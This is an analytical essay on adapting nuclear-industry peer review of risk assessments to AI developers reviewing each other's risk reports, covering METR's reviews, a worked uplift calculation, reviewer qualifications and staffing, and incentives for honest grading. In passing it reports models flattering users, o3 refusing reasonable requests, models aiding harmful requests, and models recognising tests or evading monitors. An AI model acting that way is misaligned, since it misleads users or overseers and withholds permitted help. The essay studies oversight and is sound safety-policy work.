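Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned. They summarise o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, although they group o4-mini with the models that did worse on many measures in the automated test. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, but o3 refused reasonable requests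 most often, in about 4 percent of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI published its results on the same day. It found that the two Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions.

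Neither company graded the other's risk estimates. Bowman and colleagues looked for the most worrying things a model might do if given the chance. They deliberately did not assess how likely such a chance is to arise or whether the action would succeed, both of which a risk model has to include. They also warn that their absolute scores are not meaningful, because the scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. A risk analyst therefore couldn't use a misuse score from the exercise as a failure probability.

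Still, the exercise is useful evidence that rivals can cooperate. Two close competitors agreed on a scope, loosened safeguards for each other, exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and let each other publish unflattering findings. They do not appear to have announced a second round, and no developer appears to have published a grade for a rival's risk model.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

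The closest existing practice is METR's review of Anthropic's reports. It began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy requires external review only "in certain circumstances". METR has still reviewed several reports or sections since then.

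The most instructive is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the February report. METR picked out five claims and judged each on the rigour of the analysis, whether METR agreed with it and, where applicable, how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence. It classed each problem as minor, significant or critical, reserving "critical" for problems likely to affect the report's main conclusion. It found significant problems with the rigour of three claims, and no critical problems.

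Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to being able to automate research. Most of its tests of this had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so the survey could not distinguish employees who put the chance at 40 percent from those who put it at 1 percent.

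METR found other problems with the survey. Anthropic followed up by direct message with the five respondents who initially gave a less reassuring answer, which might have pressed them to change their minds. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that the survey would help the company rule a higher danger level in or out. METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and an option for chances below 1 percent.

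It also questioned the logic connecting the survey to the conclusion. AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Ruling out full automation would therefore not rule out the danger.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. A nuclear team would separate its judgement of the risk model more clearly from its judgement of the risk. It grades the risk model rather than the plant, so it could mark a requirement "not met" even if every reviewer believed that the plant was safe.

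A nuclear report normally keeps a defect on record even if the host promises to fix it. METR (2026) instead issued two reviews, an original and an update that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The update dropped one significant problem and one minor one. The significant problem was Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, when one of them had never directly answered the key question. Because both versions were published, readers can see the defect as well as the promised repair.

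METR took a little over seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, to review a section of about five pages. It was still testing the process, and much of the work involved supporting documents and correspondence. Even so, the nuclear timetable of up to four weeks of reading and one week on site would be optimistic for a complete AI risk report.

METR's reviews of other sections raise the issue of whether a test measures what it appears to. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal dangerous goals. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. A model, unlike a pump, may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

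Two reviews of the August report followed in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

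A review confined to documents can miss a safeguard that isn't working. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. In August, it disclosed that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors with the bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). It also downgraded its February verdict. METR had not reviewed the sections on these weapons, and might not have caught the gap from the text anyway. An AI review team could do the equivalent of a nuclear plant walk-through by sampling traffic from every route into the model and checking that the filters ran.

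For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A single team that assesses four companies is well placed to make the comparison that NRC staff found missing from the nuclear reviews.

### A worked example

None of these reports gives reviewers a complete calculation to take apart, so an invented one has to serve. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people will succeed at some harmful project with its model's help. The project has five stages, and all of them must succeed. The host expects ten attempts a year and gives each stage a 0.4 chance of success without AI:

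10 per year × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.10 successes per year

The host now has to account for the effect of AI, usually called uplift. Anthropic (2026), in its September report on misuse, describes uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. The invented host measures uplift as a ratio of success rates, which it sets at 1.4. It multiplies its earlier result by 1.4 and reports 0.14 successes a year, or about one every seven years.

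The 1.4 comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave novices a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They found no significant difference in how many people completed the whole series.

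A team following the nuclear procedure might record three findings. The requirements are invented, since no shared AI standard exists:

| Requirement | Issue | Importance | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply data at the level at which researchers measured them | The host applied a per-task uplift once, to the whole chain | Applying it to every stage raises the result from 0.14 to 0.55 a year | Apply uplift by stage, or use data on people who attempted the whole chain |
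| Carry uncertainty through to the result | The host used only the central figure of 1.4. The upper bound of 2.62 would give each stage a probability of 1.05 | The model can't produce a valid upper estimate | Use a formula that keeps every probability at or below 1, and report a range |
| Account for dependence between steps | The host treated the five stages as independent and gave no reason | Dependence could make success several times more frequent | Justify independence, or model different kinds of attacker separately |

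The first correction is arithmetic. With an uplift of 1.4, each stage succeeds with probability 0.56, and ten attempts produce 0.55 successes a year, or about one every two years. But the reviewers shouldn't present 0.55 as the right answer, because it assumes that AI helps equally at every stage and that the gains accumulate, which the trial did not show for the complete series. Their finding is that the host's 0.14 doesn't follow from its evidence, and the host then has to work out what does.

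The second problem is that a stage that already succeeds 40 percent of the time can't become more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed. The host could cap the probability at 1, but that would imply that all ten attempts succeed every year. If it judged instead that AI could raise each stage to 0.7 at most, the upper estimate would be 1.7 successes a year, and at 0.9 it would be 5.9. The choice of correction therefore matters more than the original mistake, and the reviewers would want to see the reasons for it. The trial's lower bound, a multiplier of 0.74, would mean that AI made people less successful, and would give about 0.02 successes a year.

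Dependence between stages can have a large effect even before AI is considered. Suppose that half the attempts come from capable groups that succeed at each stage with probability 0.7, and half from incapable ones with probability 0.1. The average at the first stage is still 0.4, but most of the groups that reach the second stage are capable, so 0.4 is too low for the later stages. The expected number of attempts that pass all five stages is therefore 0.84 a year instead of 0.10.

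The team would probably mark all three requirements "not met". A deliberately pessimistic shortcut might have earned category I, but these errors could understate the danger.

The reviewers would also ask whether the trial fits the host's case. Its participants were novices, but the people the host worries about may be trained, and might gain more or less from AI than novices do. The host's model may also be far more capable than the mid-2025 models used in the trial. The host would have to defend relying on the trial, just as a nuclear analyst would have to defend using failure rates from an older pump design. The reviewers might also question the figure of ten attempts a year, because AI could lead more people to try.

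### New methods and missing data

Most of the techniques in this section would count as newly developed methods under the nuclear rules, because no accepted practice exists for them. Nobody has established how to use a laboratory trial to produce an estimate for real attackers, how far to trust a survey of a developer's own staff, or how to correct for a model that detects when it is being tested. Each technique would need its own technical review before anyone could grade a company's use of it.

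Nuclear utilities may not use a new method in an application while any finding about it remains open. If AI developers adopted this rule unchanged, hardly any of their risk estimates could support a decision to release a model, at least at first. They could instead allow the use of such estimates, provided they were labeled provisional wherever they appeared.

AI methods can also go out of date quickly. Once utilities have an approved way to estimate pump failures, they can use it for years. In February, Anthropic had to fall back on a staff survey because its tests were no longer very informative. By August, its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated as well, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). Approval of an AI method would therefore need an expiry date, or a condition such as "until models score above 90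 percent".

A standard may be on the way. OpenAI argued in September that standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026) reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

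Until the companies agree on a standard, reviewers can still check whether the arithmetic is valid, whether the evidence measures what the host says it does, whether the safeguards in the model are in operation, and which assumptions change the answer most. METR did much of this without a standard, and all three findings in the worked example used ordinary probability and careful reading. But without a standard, two teams might reasonably disagree about how much evidence is enough, and their grades would be hard to compare.

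The lack of accident data is a harder limit. If catastrophes happened once a year on average, there would still be a 5 percent chance of three years without any. A few years without one are therefore very weak evidence of whether the rate is once in ten years or once in a thousand. Nuclear analysts have the same difficulty with core damage, but they can count how often pumps and generators fail and use those failure rates to estimate the risk of core damage.

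AI developers could count failures of their safeguards in a similar way. If a filter let through 1 in every 1,000 harmful requests, the chance of 3,000 tests without a miss would again be about 5 percent, so a result that clean is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. That evidence covers only requests like the ones in the test. Reviewers who build filters themselves would be well placed to judge whether a determined attacker would try other kinds.

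## Finding enough qualified reviewers

An engineer who builds misuse filters can judge whether a rival tested its own filters realistically, but may never have surveyed experts or multiplied a chain of dependent probabilities. A review team has to check that work too. Nuclear teams have a similar difficulty, since hardly anyone is an authority on both earthquakes and operator error. To address this, NEI sets minimum qualifications for each reviewer and a wider range of skills for the team.

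### The nuclear qualification rules

Under the 2020 procedure for advanced reactors, NEI asks reviewers to have a degree in engineering, science or mathematics, or equivalent experience. Each also needs at least five years of nuclear experience, and at least three years either in PRA generally or in the technical area under review. An advanced degree in a relevant subject can count towards the required years of experience.

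Each reviewer should also have taken part in an earlier peer review, at least as an observer. The host may waive this requirement for someone who has done similar work, such as preparing a self-assessment or defending a PRA to a review team.

The team leader needs five years in nuclear PRA or similar activities. The draft of NEI 17-07 that Anderson returned to the NRC in December 2018 required ten years in nuclear PRA. A leader must also know the standard well, help the team reach consensus and be able to end a technical discussion. Two people may split the job, one handling the technical work and the other the timetable and the discussions. Splitting the job might help AI companies, because a good facilitator doesn't have to be a risk modeller.

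NEI recommends two to eight reviewers, depending on the scope. The 2018 draft set a minimum of five for a full review. NEI wants more than one expert on each key aspect of the model, but it does not require two people for every skill. One reviewer can cover several technical elements, and NRC staff noted in the margin of the draft that this often happens.

The regulator has a direct interest in these rules. The NRC's *Review Criteria* for a draft of the PRA standard asked whether the reviewers' qualifications were good enough to keep NRC staff review to a minimum, and whether such reviewers would find the deficiencies that significantly affect the results.

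### The trouble with résumés

Rules on reviewers' qualifications are only useful if someone checks that reviewers meet them. The 2018 draft allowed an observer to join the team partway through a review if it "becomes apparent" that the observer is qualified. In a margin comment, NRC staff asked to whom this would become apparent. They presumed that someone would then update the observer's résumé to fit, and wrote that this had happened the few times anyone questioned a reviewer's qualifications. They wanted NEI to remove the option.

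Working groups from the industry and the NRC, which began looking at gaps in the process around 2014, thought the teams were qualified but some résumés did not fully show it. These résumés led to questions when a utility later applied to the NRC. The groups proposed sending résumés to the host as soon as the organiser named the team, so that the host could settle any doubts before the visit.

NEI adopted that proposal in its later guidance. The host now receives the résumés before the team is final and must approve every member. NEI still lets a qualified observer join the team, but it dropped the "becomes apparent" wording and required the report to record any such change.

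After a review, it is hard to tell an honest reviewer with a badly written résumé from an unqualified one with an embellished résumé. Checking qualifications beforehand helps, but it gives the job to the host, which may prefer a lenient team. An AI scheme could have someone other than the host verify qualifications before any particular review is planned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme for outside auditors of AI companies, with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for specialities. The same certificates could serve for peer reviewers, but the accreditor would first have to decide what a competent AI risk modeller needs to know, and the field has not agreed on that.

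### Who would qualify in AI

The nuclear rules translate fairly easily on paper:

| Nuclear rule | Possible AI version | Likely supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant degree or equivalent experience | The same | Ample |
| Five years of nuclear experience | Five years in machine learning, security or a relevant science | Good |
| Three years in PRA or in the technical area | Three years in AI risk modelling or in the skill the reviewer covers | Tiny for modelling, better for the separate skills |
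| An earlier peer review, unless the host waives it | An earlier outside review of an AI risk report, as reviewer or host | Tiny |
| Leader with five years in PRA or similar work | Five years of quantitative risk work in any industry | Small inside AI companies |

The third row is the obstacle, because a rule that demanded three years of quantitative AI risk modelling would exclude nearly everyone. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests whether language models can stand in for panels of experts, describes quantitative risk modelling for AI as "emerging" and names cyberattacks as one of its most developed areas. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) dates from December 2025, so nobody could have used it for a full year by November 2026.

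NEI's alternative, three years of experience in the technical area under review, is more promising. Someone who had tested AI models for three years could review the host's test evidence without having built a risk model. The team would then need specialists in enough areas to cover the whole calculation, and at least one person who understood how its parts fit together.

The worked example in the previous section shows which specialists a review team needs. A threat modeller, who studies what attackers want and how they operate, would question the figure of ten attempts a year. A specialist in capability evaluation would question the use of a trial on novices, and a statistician would catch the probability above 1. If the host counted account monitoring as reducing the risk, a security specialist would look for ways around it.

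The fifth skill is expert elicitation, which means getting usable probabilities from people's judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives an idea of what a reviewer would face. It uses a two-round process in which experts investigate a question, estimate an answer, discuss it and revise. One of its models, for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, has ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability for each. Every expert therefore has to supply 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason, which takes weeks or months.

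To reduce the workload, the modellers do not ask about any factor whose probability without AI is already at least 85 percent. A reviewer can quickly check the effect of this shortcut. A probability of 0.85 can rise only to 1, so the correct result could be at most 1.18 times the estimate if one such factor is skipped, and at most 1.63 times if three are. Whether an error of that size is tolerable depends on the decision the model supports.

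The experts' answers are harder to judge. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, highly publicised failure and too little to common but duller ones. A reviewer who has run such panels would know to check whether recent news had influenced the estimates. Using experts for these panels also somewhat reduces the supply of reviewers, since an expert whose estimates went into the host's model could hardly review them afterwards.

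A team also needs expertise in the harm being modelled, since a virologist can contribute little to the review of a risk model for ransomware. Brundage and colleagues expect that some auditing organisations will lack the necessary range of expertise, and suggest that they subcontract or form consortia. A peer team has an advantage here because the organiser can choose from several companies' staff.

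### How many such people there are

Nobody appears to have counted the people who could do this work. The available figures are for much broader groups.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from several countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions, which is a lower requirement than NEI's. The study deliberately included people from policy, ethics and technical fields. For most questions, participants rated only those of the 24 risk types they knew about. The survey shows that a few hundred people with general expertise in AI risk can be found and will give up their time. It did not try to count all such experts, and the number who could check a probability model is unknown.

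*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a wider count. It estimates that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time people in 2022, including 300 in technical research, and about 1,100 in 2025, including 600 in technical work. One commenter thought the count missed dozens of organisations and was probably much too low.

The number of technical people in AI safety grew from 300 to 600 in three years, or about 26 percent a year, but a three-year experience rule delays the resulting increase in qualified reviewers. At that growth rate, the field had about 380 technical people in 2023, and only those who stayed could have three years in AI safety by late 2026. Most of them presumably do research that has little to do with risk estimates, and many work at universities or nonprofits rather than for a developer. However, this count would leave out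 any security engineer or statistician who qualified through work in another field.

The people with the most relevant experience may be at third-party evaluators such as METR, whose staff have already examined Anthropic's risk reports claim by claim. Nuclear peer review teams include contractors as well as utility employees, so an AI team could include a METR reviewer and still fit the nuclear model. But evaluators have their own work to do and are recruiting from the same small field.

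### The staffing arithmetic

Suppose six developers take part and each makes four major updates a year that call for a review. That matches the faster end of Anthropic's schedule for its risk reports. Each team has six reviewers, and each reviewer spends five weeks on the job, in line with NEI's allowance of up to four weeks of reading and one on site:

6 developers × 4 updates = 24 reviews per year

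24 reviews × 6 reviewers × 5 weeks = 720 person-weeks per year

At 45 working weeks a year, this is the work of 16 full-time people, or fewer than three per developer. Frontier AI companies could certainly pay for that. NEI estimates that hosting a review of a well-documented nuclear model takes 11 to 15 person-weeks, which for 24 reviews adds six to eight full-time people. These would largely be the same specialists who do the reviewing, because the people who can defend a risk model are best able to review another.

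The result changes a lot with the assumptions, so each row of the table below alters one of them. The last two columns compare the reviewing work with a pool of 380 people, the rough ceiling from the previous calculation, and a pool of 60, a guess at how many of those 380 might be both qualified and available. The true number could be well below 60.

| Case | Reviews per year | Full-time equivalents | Share of a pool of 60 | Share of a pool of 380 |
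|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 24 | 16 | 27% | 4% |
| Teams of two | 24 | 5.3 | 9% | 1% |
| Teams of eight | 24 | 21.3 | 36% | 6% |
| One update a year | 6 | 4 | 7% | 1% |
| Monthly updates | 72 | 48 | 80% | 13% |
| Two weeks per reviewer | 24 | 6.4 | 11% | 2% |
| Twelve developers | 48 | 32 | 53% | 8% |

The two-week case comes from the 2018 draft of NEI 17-07, in which reviewers spent the equivalent of one week preparing before the visit. Two weeks is probably too short for AI, since METR spent seven weeks on one short section of a risk report.

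With a pool of 60, each reviewer would spend 12 weeks a year away from their own company in the base case. Few employers would accept that for their best risk analysts. If companies allowed each reviewer at most two reviews a year, the scheme would need 72 reviewers, or 12 from each developer.

The averages also don't show shortages in particular skills. Suppose every team needs a biosecurity specialist, and each of the six developers employs one who qualifies. Those six people would share 24 reviews a year, so each would do four and spend 20 weeks on them, almost half of their working time. If three developers released models in the same month, their specialists would be busy with those releases, and the other three specialists would each have a review to do.

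The nuclear industry has had this kind of shortage. A working paper by NRC staff (2014) described the quality of recent reviews as variable, partly because too few people were available to review models of hazards such as fires and earthquakes. Models of ordinary equipment failures were less of a problem. The industry had decades of practice and still could not always find a fire specialist, so AI companies should expect to run out of biosecurity specialists long before they run out of engineers.

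### Reviewing only what changed

Doing fewer full reviews would reduce the reviewers' workload the most. Each developer could have one full review a year, with six reviewers working for five weeks, and treat its other three updates as limited changes. If two reviewers spent two weeks on each limited change, the annual total would fall from 720 person-weeks to 252, the equivalent of 5.6 full-time people.

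American utilities already work largely this way. In the margin of the 2018 draft, NRC staff noted that every American plant had been peer reviewed, and that the staff could not require more than a review of the parts that changed. In 2014, NRC staff described new full reviews as rare.

Limited reviews can work for a nuclear plant because it changes little from year to year and its risk model has already had a full review. AI developers would have to start with full reviews. Even then, a new AI model might be better at writing malicious code, evading its monitors and recognising tests at the same time, which can undermine assumptions throughout the risk model. Limited reviews would suit small updates and new versions of a safeguard, but for a much more capable AI model they would save time mainly by omitting the most important questions.

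### Borrowing risk analysts from other industries

Some of the missing expertise exists outside AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites work from 1988 on networks of linked probabilities and an international standard on fault trees, which are diagrams of how separate failures combine to cause an accident. A nuclear risk analyst would know fault trees well and could have written all three findings in the worked example.

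The nuclear industry may not have many analysts to spare. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reports significant difficulty in attracting and keeping qualified nuclear workers and expects the American labour market to tighten over the next decade. The American Nuclear Society advertised a panel on the growing need for risk analysts. Still, putting one nuclear analyst on each of 24 teams would take 120 person-weeks a year, or fewer than three full-time people. The industry could probably spare that many, especially if retired analysts were willing to help.

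A more serious objection is that these analysts don't know the technology. EPRI's *PRA Workforce Development*, a course outline for new nuclear risk engineers, says that after general training an engineer still needs training on the specific plant's model to be fully qualified. A nuclear engineer who needs more training to move to another reactor will need far more to move to AI. In the worked example, the borrowed analyst would see that the answer depends on whether AI can raise each stage's success rate to 0.7 or 0.9, but would have no basis for choosing between them.

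Aviation and insurance specialists would each lack some relevant experience. Aviation safety engineers know complex software, but they are more used to planning for faulty components than for attackers who search for a way past the backup. Insurers are good at pricing rare losses when they have claims records, but there are none for AI catastrophes. It therefore seems sensible to include one outside specialist on each team, alongside people who test AI models, but not to fill most of a team with outsiders.

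### Help from AI systems

AI could shorten the reading. If it cut the four weeks of preparation to two, the base case would need 432 person-weeks, or fewer than ten full-time people. A language model could trace each number in a risk report to its source, repeat the arithmetic and list any places where the text doesn't match the calculations. A person can check each of these results, so an occasional mistake would do little harm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can reproduce them.

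Letting AI systems supply the expert judgement is riskier. *Scalable Delphi* says that language models approach the accuracy of human crowds on forecasting questions whose answers are now known. But it also cites a 2024 study in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. Newer models may do better, but the lack of accident data would make that hard to check.

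Reviewers who rely on a language model also face a version of the shared-switchboard problem. Six human reviewers tend to make different mistakes, and one may catch another's. If all six rely on the same model, they may all miss the same thing, and so may every other team that uses it. The model might also be closely related to the system under review. Teams could reduce this danger by using models from several developers and by writing down their own concerns before consulting any model.

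### Training reviewers on the job

The nuclear procedure includes a way to train newcomers. An observer can follow a review from start to finish, and a "working observer" can help with it, but only a full member can issue grades or findings. NEI does not let the team count an observer's skills towards its own. After one review, the observer has the peer review experience that the rules require.

AI companies could place two observers on each of the 24 teams. If each observer attended two reviews before qualifying, 24 new reviewers would qualify each year. The observers' time would add 240 person-weeks, a third of the base case, and each team would have to spend some of its time teaching them. At each review, two more people from rival companies would also see the host's documents.

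The first teams would have nobody to learn from. Hosts would have to waive the rule on earlier peer reviews for almost everyone, or accept related experience instead. METR's reviewers have related experience, and so do the Anthropic employees who answered their questions. Putting these few people on different teams would make sense.

Observing also can't replace years of building risk models. Utilities have their own staff for that work, and EPRI divides them into model engineers, who maintain the PRA, and application engineers. EPRI has also published sample qualification cards listing the tasks a trainee should complete. AI developers would need similar permanent jobs, because a company that assembles a temporary group to write each risk report will have few experienced modellers to lend.

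Even then, the number of reviewers may not grow. In their 2014 paper, NRC staff wrote that experienced reviewers were retiring or leaving as fast as new ones learned the work, so the total remained "static and still insufficient". The industry had suggested that utilities exchange experts to help close findings, and the NRC was interested. AI companies would have to keep their reviewers as well as train them, while rivals, evaluators and governments all want to hire the same people.

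## Whether rivals can grade each other impartially

A scheme short of qualified reviewers can't be too strict about who employs them. If only six people can check a biosecurity estimate and each works for a frontier developer, a rule against using competitors would leave nobody to check it. The nuclear industry faced a similar choice and settled for fairly weak independence rules.

### What the nuclear rules require

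NEI's 2020 procedure automatically excludes only people who worked on the PRA under review, for instance by doing its calculations or building its logic models. A utility that owns several plants may use staff from one site to review another site's model. The utility's current contractors may also serve as reviewers if they worked on something else. Even someone with a connection to one part of the PRA may review a different part if the host considers this appropriate and the report mentions the connection.

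The host may question the independence of any proposed reviewer and approves every member of the team, so it can reject someone who might be hostile. The procedure gives outsiders no way to object to a reviewer who might be too friendly.

NEI's reason is that it can be hard to find reviewers who are both completely independent and sufficiently expert. The people who best understand a particular reactor design probably work for a utility that runs it or a company that services it.

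If AI companies copied the general rule unchanged, Google's cloud security staff could review a risk model from Google DeepMind. Few outsiders would accept that as a review by a rival. An AI scheme would at least have to treat the whole corporate group as the host.

### Why utilities might grade honestly

A utility that lends a reviewer has some interest in an honest result, because an accident at one plant harms the owners of all the others. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima accident, which halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and led Germany to abandon nuclear power. American utilities had founded INPO, the industry body that evaluates how well plants are run, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 because they reasoned that one accident could ruin every nuclear company.

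The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also links nuclear operators financially. After an accident, the plant's own insurance pays first. If claims exceed it, every operator owes a contribution for each reactor it runs, up to a cap. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the Act limits liability to the maximum insurance available to the industry, but that this limit does not reduce the risk of harm.

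An invented example suggests that the fear of losing its whole business gives a company a much stronger reason to review rivals honestly than the shared bill does. Suppose the owners of 100 reactors split $5 billion of accident claims equally, at $50 million per reactor. If a reviewer finds a defect, and repairing it prevents an accident that would happen once in 100,000 years, the expected saving is $500 a year per reactor, or $5,000 for a company with ten. That is less than it costs to lend a specialist for several weeks. If the accident would also cost the company $10 billion because the public turned against nuclear power, the repair is worth another $100,000 a year to it.

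Insurance gives a utility a reason to welcome criticism of its plant. According to Camacho, insurers treat INPO's best practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what premium to charge. Kierans and colleagues cite research involving judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that thoroughly documenting good governance can reduce an operator's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get.

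INPO also seems to have improved how plants run. Camacho reports that MIT researchers who modelled its effects in 1998 found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told him that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so members can save money as well as avoid accidents.

This is only indirect evidence about honest grading. INPO was 19 years old by then, and anyone modeling its influence has to separate it from the effects of other changes in those years, such as those in equipment and regulation. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. A review team could also be frank about sloppy maintenance while being lenient about a colleague's probability model.

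Newcomers may not naturally feel a sense of shared fate. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. A former NRC official told him that new companies have not yet seen the benefits of membership and are more likely to regard it as red tape. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven further companies, so some of the reluctance may be temporary.

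### How AI developers differ

Many American utilities serve separate regions, and a household can rarely switch to another company's reactor. But AI developers offer similar products to the same customers. If a bad grade delays one company's release or worries its clients, its rivals can take the business within weeks.

The developers share some risk, because a catastrophe involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them, and an honest review might prevent such a catastrophe. But a milder embarrassment for one company may well benefit the others, which gives reviewers from those companies mixed motives when they find an ordinary defect.

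AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson contributions. If one developer's model caused $5 billion of damage, its rivals would owe nothing. If six developers agreed to split such losses equally, each would owe about $830 million, a much larger share than in an industry with 100 reactors. A repair to one member's model that cut the yearly chance of the loss by 1 in 1,000 would be worth about $830,000 a year to every member. Shared liability could be a stronger incentive in AI than in nuclear power, although a company that thought itself safer than the rest would have little reason to join.

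Negligence law offers a partial substitute for impartial grading. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts may ask what was reasonable as well as what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. By the same reasoning, if developers all gave one another good grades for a weak safeguard, they couldn't count on a court to accept it merely because everyone used it.

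Individual reviewers have conflicts of their own. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers often move between the leading companies. A reviewer may have to judge the work of former colleagues, or may hope to be hired by the company under review. Many also own shares in their employer. A reviewer who kept shares in a former employer could lose money by reporting a serious defect there.

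Some developers also own stakes in their rivals, as Google does in Anthropic and Microsoft does in OpenAI. A Google employee who reviewed Anthropic would work for a company that gains as a competitor when Anthropic loses customers but loses as an investor when Anthropic's value falls. These opposing interests would not necessarily cancel out.

An AI scheme could require reviewers to disclose such ties, exclude anyone who owns shares in the host, and impose a waiting period on former employees. Each rule would shrink the pool of reviewers. If only six biosecurity specialists qualify, and one works for the host and another left it last year, only four can review that host.

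### What a reviewer risks by being honest

Under reciprocal review, the host will later grade the companies that graded it. A simple model shows how this could discourage honest findings. Suppose that a reviewer discovers a serious defect, and that reporting it is worth $3 million to the reviewer's employer, because the repair makes a disaster that would hurt everyone less likely. The host resents the finding. If its staff get the chance to review the employer, they will grade harshly and cause $10 million of delay and embarrassment. Reporting the defect is then worthwhile for the employer only if

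$3 million > chance of retaliation × $10 million

The chance of retaliation therefore has to be below 30 percent. When two companies always review each other, retaliation is certain and the employer loses a net $7 million. With six developers and random assignment, the host is one of five companies that might review the employer next, so the chance of retaliation is one in five. The expected cost is then $2 million, and the employer comes out $1 million ahead.

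That result depends on the host forgetting quickly. The table shows what happens if the host retaliates at its first opportunity and its grudge lasts for several reviews:

| Arrangement | Chance of retaliation | Expected cost | Net result for the reviewer's employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair | 100% | $10 million | −$7 million |
| Random, grudge lasts one review | 20% | $2 million | +$1 million |
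| Random, grudge lasts two reviews | 36% | $3.6 million | −$0.6 million |
| Random, grudge lasts four reviews | 59% | $5.9 million | −$2.9 million |

If every developer had four reviews a year, as in the staffing example in the previous section, a year-long grudge would undo the benefit of random assignment. The dollar figures are invented, and a larger shared benefit would change the answer. But with only six companies, random assignment does more to delay retaliation than to prevent it.

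Pooled teams instead combine staff from several companies. If each team has one member from each of the five rivals, the host's employee is certain to sit on the team that reviews the first reviewer's employer, but has one vote in five and needs two allies to win a majority. If that gave the host a 10 percent chance of changing an important grade, the expected cost would fall to $1 million.

A pooled team protects honest reviewers less well when skills are scarce. If the host's employee is the only biosecurity specialist on the team, the others will probably defer to that person on biosecurity. Pooling also does not prevent leniency if all six companies prefer easy grades, which they might, since each could go along with easy grades without being threatened by another.

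Anonymous findings would make it harder for the host to know which company to punish. A host guessing at random among five companies would be right only a fifth of the time. It could often do better, though, because its staff would have spent a week answering the reviewers' questions and could guess, for example, that a finding about virology came from the virologist.

A chair from an organisation that trains no frontier models could be more effective. The chair could assign the reviewers, check the evidence for each finding and present the findings to the host as those of the whole team. Over time, the chair could compare how reviewers from each company grade different hosts. If one company's staff marked far more requirements "not met" at a particular rival than their teammates did, the chair could ask them to justify the difference.

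### When a rival grades too harshly

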